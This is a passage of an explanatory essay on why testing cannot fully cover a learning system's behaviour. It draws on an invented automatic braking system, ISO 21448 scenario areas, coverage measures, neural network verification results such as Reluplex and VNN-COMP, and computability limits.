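# Mapping what is known and unknown about a learning system's behaviour, and why testing cannot cover all of it

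## What testing can tell us about a learning system

A learning system gets at least part of its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Image classifiers, chatbots and the perception software of driverless cars are common examples. Engineers choose a model, a set of training examples and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples. The finished program contains no written description of, say, a pedestrian, so people mostly have to run it and observe the results to learn how it behaves.

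The input space is the set of all inputs, or sequences of inputs, that a system could receive. For a system with a camera, it includes every picture the camera could deliver. Nobody could try them all, so testers work with samples. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes the soundness of samples, meaning that each is a legitimate example of an input, from their completeness, meaning that together they cover the whole input space. The study's committee had training data in mind, but the distinction also applies to test data. The committee considers completeness much harder to achieve because real-world data keep changing, rare events are hard to record, and events that have not yet happened cannot be recorded at all.

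### An invented braking system

The example in this section is an automatic braking system for city cars. The system, its makers and its test results are invented. A camera films the road ahead, a neural network trained on street pictures marks any pedestrian in the image, and a hand-written program applies the brakes if the car is about to hit that person. Only the neural network learned its behaviour from data, but that is enough to make the whole a learning system. The test team describes every situation by ten conditions, each with five levels.

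| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Light | full sun, overcast, dusk, street-lit night, unlit night |
| Weather | dry, light rain, heavy rain, fog, snow |
| Road surface | dry asphalt, wet asphalt, cobbles, gravel, ice |
| Speed of the car | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 km/h |
| Pedestrian | adult, child, stooping person, wheelchair user, person pushing a bicycle |
| Movement | standing, crossing from the left, crossing from the right, approaching, walking away |
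| Contrast of clothing with background | very low, low, medium, high, very high |
| Share of the body hidden | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 per cent |
| Surroundings | empty street, parked cars, shop fronts, roadworks, crowd |
| Camera lens | clean, dusty, wet, scratched, partly iced |

The levels give nearly ten million combinations, and each combination still stands for countless different pictures.

A system's operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which its makers intend it to work. In driving, the usual term is operational design domain. The International Organization for Standardization, or ISO (2022), in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, defines it as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". A note adds that "designed" here means "specified". An operating domain therefore records what the makers intend,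 and they can include snow in it without having any evidence of how the system behaves in snow.

A test also needs a way to decide whether the output was acceptable, which testers call a test oracle. In the braking example, a dummy pedestrian stands or moves in the car's path, and the oracle only has to check whether the car stopped short of the dummy. For a program that summarises novels, people would first have to agree on what makes a summary acceptable. The makers require the car to stop short in at least 99 of every 100 runs, in every combination of conditions.

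### A test measures, an evaluation judges

The glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes test and evaluation as a single process, in which testers compare a system with its requirements and someone then evaluates the results. Suppose a car stops for a dummy in 100 out of 100 runs at dusk, at 30 km/h, in light rain. The test result is a measurement of those 100 runs. Evaluating the car's braking as reliable at dusk is a judgement that also covers runs nobody made, such as those at 27 km/h or with a different coat on the dummy.

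Engineers make this kind of leap all the time, often with good reason. A steel beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five, because a well-confirmed theory of bending connects the two loads. Learned components usually lack such a theory. The guidebook calls them black boxes, meaning that the reasoning behind their outputs is obscure, and notes that they may have no underlying physics model that consistently predicts their behaviour. Its example is a vision component that triggers a stop command whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. That component would pass any number of tests on real stop signs, and testers would find the fault only if they happened to show it another object of that shade.

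The Department of Defense concludes that black-box software and AI components "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios". It sees a similar difficulty in some large conventional programs, which it considers nearly impossible to analyse thoroughly. The conclusion is only that performance in untested scenarios is unknown, so it could turn out to be good.

### Three regions

The team can use test results to divide the operating domain into three regions. In the known-acceptable region, there is enough test evidence to say that performance meets the stated requirement. In the known-unacceptable region, tests have shown that performance falls short. The unknown region contains all other conditions, where the evidence does not support either conclusion.

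Suppose the car stops short of the dummy in all of 500 runs at dusk on a dry road at 30 km/h, with the other conditions held fixed. That combination is known-acceptable. On an unlit road, with the dummy in dark clothing, the car hits it in 30 of 100 runs, so that combination is known-unacceptable. A third combination, in fog, was tested only ten times and stays in the unknown region, even though the car stopped short every time. Ten clean runs are weak evidence that the system is acceptable, because a system that hits the dummy in 5 of every 100 runs, five times the permitted rate, would still produce ten clean runs in a row about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

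The team did all its track work between May and September and made no runs in snow. The detector might find pedestrians better in snow than anywhere else, because dark coats stand out against a white street, or it might miss half of them. The team's records would be identical in both cases. A few weeks of winter testing could take snow out of the unknown region without changing the network, and a supplier who had already run those tests would have a different map of the same system. "Unknown" therefore describes the evidence a team has about a system. ISO uses the word in a similar way when it notes that a performance insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in a system's life; the insufficiency exists either way.

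So a map can go out of date even when the test records are intact. The National Academies point out that retraining produces a newer version of the model, which somebody has to evaluate again. If the makers retrain the detector on winter pictures, the old detector's 500 clean runs at dusk count as evidence about the new one only if the makers can explain why the results should carry over.

### Two boundaries that look alike on a chart

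The performance boundary is where, in the input space, a small change in conditions makes acceptable performance unacceptable. The limit of tested conditions is where the test evidence ends, regardless of how the system performs beyond it. The two are easy to confuse because both appear on a chart of results as the edge of the area marked "acceptable".

In the braking example, the team tests the car on an unlit road at all five speeds. It meets the requirement at 10, 20 and 30 km/h and fails it at 40 and 50, so the performance boundary lies somewhere between 30 and 40 km/h. In full sun, the team tests only at 10, 20 and 30 km/h, because the long straight of the track is under repair, and the car passes every time. Both charts show passes only up to 30 km/h. On the unlit road, this is because the car failed at higher speeds, so the makers have to improve the system or restrict its use. In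 full sun, the car's performance at higher speeds is still unknown, so the team should test it at 40 and 50 km/h when the straight reopens.

A buyer who mistakes the limit of tested conditions for a performance boundary will switch off a system that may work perfectly well at 50 km/h in the sun. It is more dangerous to assume that there is no performance boundary nearby because the records show no failures, since the boundary could lie at 31 km/h.

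A real performance boundary is also rarely a single number. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined how much sensor noise a learned driving planner could tolerate in each of six scenarios. A common limit, a noise level of 50, was lower than necessary in four of them. The paper therefore proposes a separate threshold for each scenario, with a confidence interval around it, since a boundary found by testing is still an estimate.

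### Coverage and test adequacy

Coverage is the share of a defined set of items, such as conditions or combinations of conditions, that a set of tests has exercised. A coverage figure means little unless the reader knows what the items are. If the braking team runs 1,000 different combinations that together include every level in the table except snow, it has covered 49 of the 50 levels, or 98 per cent, but only about one in ten thousand of the combinations.

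The Department of Defense uses "coverage" somewhat differently. Its guidebook describes coverage as "the spectrum of input conditions under which the system is understood", and in the next sentence as the sum of the conditions and combinations that define the envelope in which people expect the system to perform. That envelope is close to what this field otherwise calls the operating domain, and the conditions under which anyone understands the system are normally a small part of it. Treating coverage as a share connects the two definitions, because it measures how much of the range promised by the makers has been tested.

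In the guidebook, test adequacy means that the testers' way of choosing samples is comprehensive and thorough across those input conditions. The Department separates this from the quality of each test, which is its realism and fidelity at an individual test point, such as whether the dummy looks like a person to the camera. Quantity means having enough test points, suitably spread. Repeating one test gives some information about how much the system varies, but does not characterise it across the conditions it will meet. Quality and quantity compete for the same budget. According to the guidebook, methods that get through large numbers of circumstances can do so only by making simplifying assumptions, and the most accurate tests are slow and expensive. The braking team could simulate a million snowy streets by the weekend, but how much that would reveal about real snow depends on how realistic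 the simulated snow is.

The guidebook also warns against confusing coverage of conditions with code coverage, a standard measure of how much of a program's source code the tests have executed. The two differ especially widely for a learned component. A typical image network performs the same sequence of operations on every picture, so a single photograph of an empty street can execute practically all of the detector's code. Code coverage does not measure the numerical parameters that hold what the detector learned in training.

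### The four scenario areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the car industry standard that supplied the definition of the operational design domain, has its own scheme for sorting what developers know from what they do not. It covers hazards in vehicles where nothing is broken, while a companion series, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed chip. The hazards in ISO 21448 come from what ISO calls functional insufficiencies, meaning that either the specification leaves something out or the technology is not capable enough. ISO considers such causes particularly relevant to machine learning. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. ISO calls the circumstance that leads to such a mistake the triggering condition. The current edition of ISO 21448 dates from June 2022, and ISO lists it as due for revision.

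The unit of the scheme is the scenario, a sequence of scenes over time, such as a car driving past a row of parked vans while a child steps out between two of them. A hazardous scenario is one that causes hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the resulting four areas:

- area 1: known scenarios that are not hazardous
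- area 2: known hazardous scenarios
- area 3: unknown hazardous scenarios
- area 4: unknown scenarios that are not hazardous

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that the standard requires the developer to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly. If the risk is too high, the developer modifies the system and evaluates the risk again. The options include better components and restrictions on the function, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). The makers of the invented braking system, for example, might add an infrared camera or exclude unlit roads above 30 km/h from the operating domain.

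Developers cannot work through the unknown hazardous scenarios in this way, because nobody has a list of them. Instead, ISO requires them to show statistically, with sufficient confidence, that the remaining risk from such scenarios meets an acceptance criterion fixed beforehand. Reichenbächer and colleagues describe searching for these scenarios by varying scenario parameters systematically or at random. Betschinske and colleagues add exploration in real traffic and long-term tests with fleets of vehicles. They also work through the standard's example of a criterion, under which emergency braking without cause must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Dividing the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by that year's number of rear-end collisions gives the average distance between collisions, and the average distance between false brakings must be at least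 as long. Because this criterion does not cover other hazardous behaviour, such as missing a pedestrian, developers have to repeat the procedure for each kind, so one system can need several maps.

Harmless scenarios need less work. ISO's stated goals concern the two hazardous areas, though *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes enlarging, or at least maintaining, the safe areas as part of the same aim. Testers looking for unknown hazardous scenarios will also find harmless ones, since they cannot tell in advance which kind will come next. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a hazardous scenario moves between the areas. A simulator generates a layout in which a navigation system violates its safety limits, and this layout counts as a discovery from area 3. Engineers record it, which moves it to area 2, and work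 out a remedy. Once they can show that the risk is acceptable, the layout moves to area 1.

In drawings of the four areas, the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that it does not represent risk, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how bad the harm would be. A developer could therefore remove a thousand rare scenarios from area 3 and leave most of the risk in place. The developer also cannot tell from the drawing how large the hazardous areas are. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found that ISO 21448 offers 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability of occurrence. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines the central term "hazardous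 behaviour".

### How the four areas relate to the three regions

Area 1 roughly matches the known-acceptable region and area 2 the known-unacceptable region, while areas 3 and 4 together make up most of the unknown region. The standard can separate areas 3 and 4 because whether an undiscovered scenario is hazardous is a fact about the vehicle, but drawing the line between them would require already knowing how the vehicle behaves in every scenario. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a row of parked vehicles, a scenario that becomes hazardous, in the standard's sense, if the car behaves hazardously in it. A tester who has not run the scenario has no grounds for putting it in either area, so a map built from evidence has to leave the two together. ISO seems to have moved a little in this direction. Its 2021 draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the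 intended functionality* titled the evaluation chapters "known hazardous scenarios (Area 2)" and "unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3)", while the 2022 edition has only "known scenarios" and "unknown scenarios".

The word "known" also means different things in the two schemes. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* uses it for what people know beforehand about a scenario's occurrence in operation. Snow is known to the braking team in that sense, since it is in the table. In the three regions, snow is unknown because no test supports a verdict. ISO calls such a triggering condition "potential" until somebody has established that it can set off a harmful reaction. The distinction matters to a test team because a listed but untested condition needs a test, while a condition missing from the table has to be discovered first, which is the harder problem of corner cases.

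"Hazardous" and "unacceptable" also differ in meaning. A known hazardous scenario can be so rare that the developer's overall risk stays within the criterion, which makes the scenario acceptable under ISO. The braking team's requirement applies to every combination of conditions separately, so the same scenario would stay in the known-unacceptable region however rare it was. A system can also fail a requirement without putting anyone at risk. If the makers also required a gentle stop, a car that stopped well short of the dummy but with a harmless jolt would fail that test.

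## Why every input cannot be tested

A learning system usually has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are greyscale and have only 784 pixels (28 by 28). Each pixel has one of 256 brightness levels, so there are 256^784 possible images of this size, or about 10^1888. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10^100 different prompts.

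The braking team's ten conditions greatly simplify the street, but they still give 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. Running each combination once, at one minute per run, would take 18.6 years of continuous testing. A single run is poor evidence of whether the system meets a requirement of 99 successes in 100, and 100 runs of each combination would take about 1,860 years. The car also encounters combinations in sequence, such as when it leaves a dark underpass for a sunlit street, and there are about 95 trillion ordered pairs of combinations.

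Nearly all of the 10^1888 pictures look like static, and a team could reasonably ignore them, but the pictures that matter are also too numerous to test. If no pixel in a clear picture of a digit is completely black or white, each pixel can become one level brighter, become one level darker or stay as it is. That gives 3^784, or about 10^374, pictures, and a person would see the same digit in every one of them.

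### How ordinary engineering avoids the problem

Conventional systems have huge input spaces too. A program that adds two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, and its testers try only a handful. They can do this because they know something about how the program behaves on the inputs in between.

The brakes themselves are an example. Once a car travelling at speed v starts braking at a steady rate a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. With a = 7 metres per second squared, that is about 5 metres from 30 km/h and 14 metres from 50 km/h. If track tests at those two speeds agree with the formula, the team can calculate the distance from 40 km/h, about 9 metres, without a test at that speed. The formula might fail on ice, but the team would know why and could test ice separately.

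A written rule serves the same purpose in software. Suppose the hand-written part of the system applies the brakes whenever the car would reach the pedestrian in less than 1.5 seconds. Testers try values just below, at and just above 1.5. They can also read the program and see that one line handles every larger value, with no special case for 7.2 seconds. This is part of what Sifakis (2026) means in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* by describing trust in traditional systems as based on evidence. That evidence comes from formal verification, fault tolerance and known operating limits as well as testing.

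The US Defense Department's Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment considers comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states feasible only if testers can describe the system's performance envelope (*Developmental Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence*, undated web page). Testers can then interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them, but the office considers this difficult without theory, which learned components lack.

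### Why interpolation fails for learned functions

Nobody wrote the rule that relates a learned component's behaviour on one input to its behaviour on the next. Between the training examples, its outputs are whatever the form of the model and the training procedure produce.

Learned systems often give good outputs for inputs outside their training examples, and they would be useless if they didn't. But those outputs can change suddenly from one input to a similar one. An adversarial input is one that a network misclassifies because someone has altered it slightly. The original and altered versions may look identical to a person.

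In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) measured how far an input could change before a network's answer changed. The network advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, and their method, explained below, can establish that no input within a given distance changes the advice. They picked five arbitrary inputs. Around three of them, the advice stayed the same when every input number moved by up to 0.1, on the scale the network uses. Around the other two, it stayed the same for changes of up to 0.025, but some change of at most 0.05 altered it. Running the network on only the five inputs would not have revealed this difference.

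The Defense Department office's remark that machine learning systems "often exhibit chaotic changes in response to small input variations" is too strong for some parts of an input space and correct for others, but testers do not know in advance which parts are which.

### How many tests a limit on steepness would require

If the braking team somehow knew a limit on how fast performance can change, it could work out how many tests would be enough. The stopping margin is the distance in metres between the stopped car and the dummy, and it is negative if the car goes too far. For simplicity, the calculation treats all ten conditions as continuous quantities from 0 to 1 and ignores random variation between runs, so each combination has exactly one stopping margin. If no condition changes by more than r, the margin changes by at most L × r metres, where L is the steepness limit.

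Now suppose that the car stops with at least e metres to spare in every test. Starting from a tested combination, the team can move every condition by up to e/L and lose at most L × e/L = e metres, so the car still stops in time. One test therefore covers a box whose sides have length 2e/L. Covering the whole range of one condition takes L/(2e) boxes side by side, rounded up if necessary. With d conditions, the number of tests is

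N = (L / 2e)^d.

If L is 10 metres and e is 1 metre, each box has sides of length 0.2 and five tests cover one condition. Ten conditions then need 5^10 tests, which is the size of the team's table. Five levels per condition would therefore be enough if the margin never changed by more than ten metres across the full range. If it can change twice as fast, the team needs ten levels per condition and 10^10 tests, 1,024 times as many. Each further condition multiplies the total by the number of levels.

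Rearranging the tests cannot reduce the number needed. Each box has a volume of (2e/L)^d and the whole space has a volume of 1, so any smaller number of boxes leaves a gap. Within that gap, the margin could fall from e to below zero without exceeding the steepness limit, and the team would see the same test results. The team needs fewer tests if the car stops with more to spare, since a margin of three metres makes each box three times as wide in every direction. It needs even fewer if only a few conditions matter. If the margin depended on just three of the ten conditions, the team would need 125 tests. Methods that cover combinations of only two or three conditions at a time rely on a similar assumption.

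In practice, the team does not know L. Two test results give a minimum for L, but the margin may change faster elsewhere. Engineers can calculate an upper limit from a network's weights by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. This limit is usually much higher than the true L, which makes the grid too fine to test. The true L can also be high. Suppose that changing the pixels of a digit by one brightness level, 1/255 of the full range, can move a classifier's score by a full point. Then L is at least 255. With half a point to spare at each test, the grid needs 255 levels per pixel, so testing it is hardly less work than testing every possible picture.

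### Proofs that cover a whole region

All these numbers are counts of tests, but a proof can cover infinitely many inputs without testing any. For example, one can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even. Neural network verification applies this idea to a trained network. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights, a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. It then proves that the condition holds throughout the region, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or stops without an answer.

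Most of this work concerns networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs to get a total z, then outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a tiny network with one input x and two ReLUs, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) and are added to give the output. Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1 and the task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A typical modern verifier would proceed as follows.

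1. It searches for a counterexample by trying promising inputs, and finds none.
2. It sends the whole range of x through the network at once. Each node outputs something between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. That is too wide to prove the claim, because the calculation allows both nodes to output 1 together, which no single x can cause.
3. It splits the problem in two. If x is zero or more, the nodes output x and 0, so the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, they output 0 and −x, and the sum is again at most 1.
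4. Since the output stays below 1.5 in both cases, the claim holds for every number from −1 to 1.

Verification can be slow because it involves splitting nodes into cases. Each node can be on or off, so a network with n nodes may need up to 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 nodes. A good verifier avoids most of them. The *Reluplex* method starts with a provisional value for every node and temporarily lets some of these values break the network's rules. It repairs them one by one with an extended version of the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It splits a node into its two cases only after repairing that node five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the nodes was enough to determine the state of all the others.

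### The aircraft networks

The networks in the study were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The developers originally stored the system's advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing it with 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right.

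Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to prove that a network contains no faults, since its inputs vary continuously. They instead wrote down ten properties for a verifier to check. Two of them state that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. The verifier proved both on all 42 networks to which they applied. Another property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The verifier proved it on 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on four others. It also found an input on which one network gave advice inconsistent with the original table, a discrepancy that simulations had already revealed.

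Verifiers have improved considerably since then. Researchers now compare them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which still includes the aircraft networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three verifiers settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 of the properties and refuted 47.

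### Why larger networks remain difficult

Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, which places the problem in the class known as NP. To show that it is as hard as anything in that class, they built networks that encode logic puzzles. In such a puzzle, the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause on a list holds, for example "A or B or C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

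1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + C))

equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it does not, and a ReLU node can calculate it. Adding the results for n clauses gives n only if all of them hold. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Nobody knows a method that does so, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

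*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) pointed out gaps in the original proof but found no reason to doubt its conclusion. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof in the journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the problem remains hard in the worst case when inputs are restricted to a smaller region, as long as the region has some extent in every direction.

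Such results describe the worst networks someone could construct, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. The competition gives a better idea of what is possible in practice. The table lists some of the results Kaulen and colleagues report for the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN.

| Task | Parameters | Input numbers | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
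| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Small colour pictures, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small pictures from three collections (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |

The solved shares do not measure how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary question, because the people who propose the tasks select them for difficulty. For CIFAR-100, for example, they removed pictures for which a simple method already gave a proof. In the sentence task, each region surrounds many rewordings of one sentence. Most of the properties in that task were refuted, meaning that the region contains at least one point that the network misclassifies. Such a point may not correspond to any actual sentence, because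 the region consists of lists of 30 numbers.

The 2026 competition had 3,618 questions about 553 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN won again, and vibecheck came second. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, takes about 150,000 numbers as input. The questions about it involve changing anywhere from one pixel to all of them.

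Researchers still have to shrink networks of newer designs before checking them. One task uses vision transformers, image networks related in design to language models, cut down to two or three layers. These smaller networks classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. The task closest to the invented pedestrian detector uses the object detector YOLO, with its main part replaced by a much smaller network that takes pictures of 52 by 52 pixels as input. The big language models, with many billions of parameters, are far too large to check this way.

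### What a proof needs and what it leaves out

A verifier needs a formal specification, which is a mathematical statement of the inputs to check and the acceptable outputs. Engineers could write one for the aircraft networks because each input is a physical quantity. For example, "the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left" translates into ranges for distance and angle.

Even then, the statement can fail to capture what people want. One of the ten properties of Katz and colleagues required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The verifier found violations in 35 networks. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and the researchers later concluded that this was acceptable, so the fault was in the specification. A specification that is too weak would be more dangerous, because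 the proof would be valid but would not establish everything people need.

Nobody can write down exactly which of all possible pictures show a pedestrian, which is largely why the pedestrian detector has to be a trained network. Researchers usually try to prove a weaker property called local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every picture that differs only slightly from a given one. A person labels that picture, and the proof extends the label to the similar pictures.

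These surroundings are small. In the camera task in the table, a typical region covers camera movements of up to a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of up to 0.00025 degrees, so a proof for one street scene would not apply to a camera mounted one centimetre higher. Even if a verifier could prove robustness around any 28 by 28 picture for changes of up to one brightness level in each pixel, each proof would cover about 10^374 pictures, and covering all possible pictures would take at least 10^1514 proofs. Testers would therefore still have to choose a sample of pictures to run proofs on.

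Complete coverage is possible, however, for a small network whose inputs engineers can describe in full. Kaulen and colleagues describe a task, cersyve, that requires proofs over the entire range of states of a controlled system. Its networks have two to six inputs and at most a few thousand parameters, and the winning verifier settled all 12 questions.

A proof about the network also leaves out the rest of the system. The competition checks networks by themselves, whereas a separate competition, described by Sasaki and colleagues (2026), checks a network together with the system it controls. In the braking example, the detector might find every pedestrian in a region, but the car might still hit one because the hand-written program brakes too late. Similarly, Katz and colleagues proved properties of the advice but left it to future work to verify that aircraft following it avoid each other.

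Finally, the mathematics behind many verifiers assumes exact numbers, but computers round. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one type of hardware and satisfied it on another. The organisers changed the rules for 2026 so that a counterexample must lie exactly inside the specified region and a fixed version of the software checks the output. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier keeps its points, but the result does not overrule another verifier's claim of a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because results very close to the limit can still change with the details of the calculation. Verifiers can also contain programming errors. To catch these, one task consists entirely of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof probably means a bug.

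### What logic adds

Around 1970, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. One collision with a test dummy proves that a braking system can fail to prevent a collision, but a passed test rules out only one possible failure. The remark is not true of every program. If a program has only 16 possible inputs, always gives the same output for the same input and passes on all 16, testing has shown that it has no bugs of the kind tested for. Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all, or infinitely many.

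Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, express the asymmetry in logical terms. To say that a program has an exploit is to say that at least one input makes it do something forbidden, so a single example proves it. The claim that a program has no exploit is about all inputs, and when there are infinitely many, no finite list of passed tests can establish it, though a proof can. Kang and Kim also argue that a very good AI system for suggesting attacks would find more exploits in the same time, but its failure to find one would still not reliably indicate safety. With any computable limit on the number of attempts, the search finds no exploit in infinitely many programs that have one.

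Proofs about programs in general also have limits. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs or none have it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this line of work to AI systems that write programs and submit them to a gatekeeper. In its example, programs are forbidden to open a safe. A program that runs a calculation and then opens the safe is harmless exactly when the calculation never ends. A gatekeeper that could certify every harmless program could therefore also certify every endless calculation, which Alan Turing's work of 1936 rules out.

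One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that looks for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Whether such a number exists is Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026. The program passed every test Pérez-Acle ran, up to a million steps, but nobody could say whether it would ever open the safe. Other requirements are even harder to check. A gatekeeper can at least confirm that a program has opened the safe by watching it do so. If the rule is that every request must eventually receive an answer, the gatekeeper cannot confirm a violation by watching, because a missing answer might still arrive.

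These theorems concern guarantees for every possible program and do not imply that a guarantee is impossible to prove for any particular one. Pérez-Acle explicitly does not claim that AI agents in use will fail. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction was not typical and depended on programs built to cause it. A gatekeeper can also avoid the impossible task of classifying every program correctly by rejecting any program it cannot check, even if that program is harmless. People who want a guarantee can ask developers to write programs in a form that makes proof easy.

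The theorems do not apply to the invented pedestrian detector on its own, because it receives a picture of fixed size, performs a fixed number of operations and stops. There are finitely many such pictures, so in principle all of them could be checked. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verification is NP-complete for networks only four nodes wide that run once from input to output, which means that it may take extremely long but an answer can always be found. If such a network uses exact arithmetic and can feed its output back into its input without limit, it can carry out any computation that a computer program can, and Turing's result applies. A physical computer has limited memory and therefore finitely many states, so even with this feedback the question can be answered in principle.

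Even when a requirement can be checked in principle, the check may take too long to be useful to a test team. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit on programs makes every requirement checkable, but that a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs. Checking the digit classifier exhaustively would mean running it on each of the 10^1888 pictures, which would take more than 10^1871 years at a billion pictures per second.

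## Dividing the operating domain and measuring coverage

A team that can test only a tiny share of all inputs has to choose that share sensibly and describe what it left out. The usual procedure comes from combinatorial testing, a branch of software testing. The team states the operating domain, describes it by a list of conditions, called factors, with a few levels each, removes the combinations that cannot occur, chooses a coverage measure and reports the gaps. The braking team's table has ten factors with five levels each.

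The operating domain comes first because it determines what 100 per cent coverage means. If the makers exclude partly iced lenses from the domain, the team can delete that level, and its coverage may rise without any new tests. But lenses will still ice up, so the exclusion protects pedestrians only if the car can detect the ice and warn the driver.

### Choosing factors and levels

A factor belongs in the table if it might affect performance and the testers can control it, or at least record it. A longer list makes the team less likely to overlook something important, but it also requires more tests. How many more depends on whether the team counts complete combinations or pairs of levels. An eleventh factor with five levels would multiply the number of complete combinations by five, to almost 49 million, but raise the number of pairs only from 1,125 to 1,375. A team that counts pairs can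 therefore include a factor it is unsure about without adding much to what it has to cover.

Each level treats many different situations as one. "Dusk" covers half an hour or more of changing light, and the team hopes that the detector works equally well throughout. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, call such a grouping a believed equivalence. Experts propose it, and it stands as long as all tests with the same levels give the same result. In one of their examples, experts expect a detector to find the vehicle ahead on any straight road in sunny weather, until it misses a white vehicle on a snow-covered road. The engineers must then either repair the detector or refine the categories, which they can do by splitting a level, for instance into white vehicles and vehicles of other colours, or by adding a factor for snow.

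The braking team needs to apply this rule with care because test results vary by chance. Failure rates of 1 per cent in early dusk and 20 per cent in late dusk would show that the dusk level is too coarse, but one collision and one clean stop would not. Splitting dusk in two would add 45 pairs to the table, one for each level of the other nine factors, and almost two million complete combinations.

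For measurable factors such as speed, the team must also decide where to put the levels. Even spacing makes results easy to read and compare. Spacing based on traffic data puts more tests at the values cars encounter most often, which helps the team estimate how the system will do on an average day. If the team already suspects trouble between 30 and 40 km/h, it will probably learn more from an extra level at 35 than from one at 15.

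### Removing impossible combinations

Some combinations in the braking table cannot occur. Asphalt does not stay dry in heavy rain, and an empty street has nothing to hide part of a pedestrian's body. These two rules exclude only five of the 1,125 pairs: heavy rain with dry asphalt, and an empty street with each of the four hidden-share levels above zero. But they remove 1,890,625 complete combinations, or 19 per cent, and leave 7,875,000.

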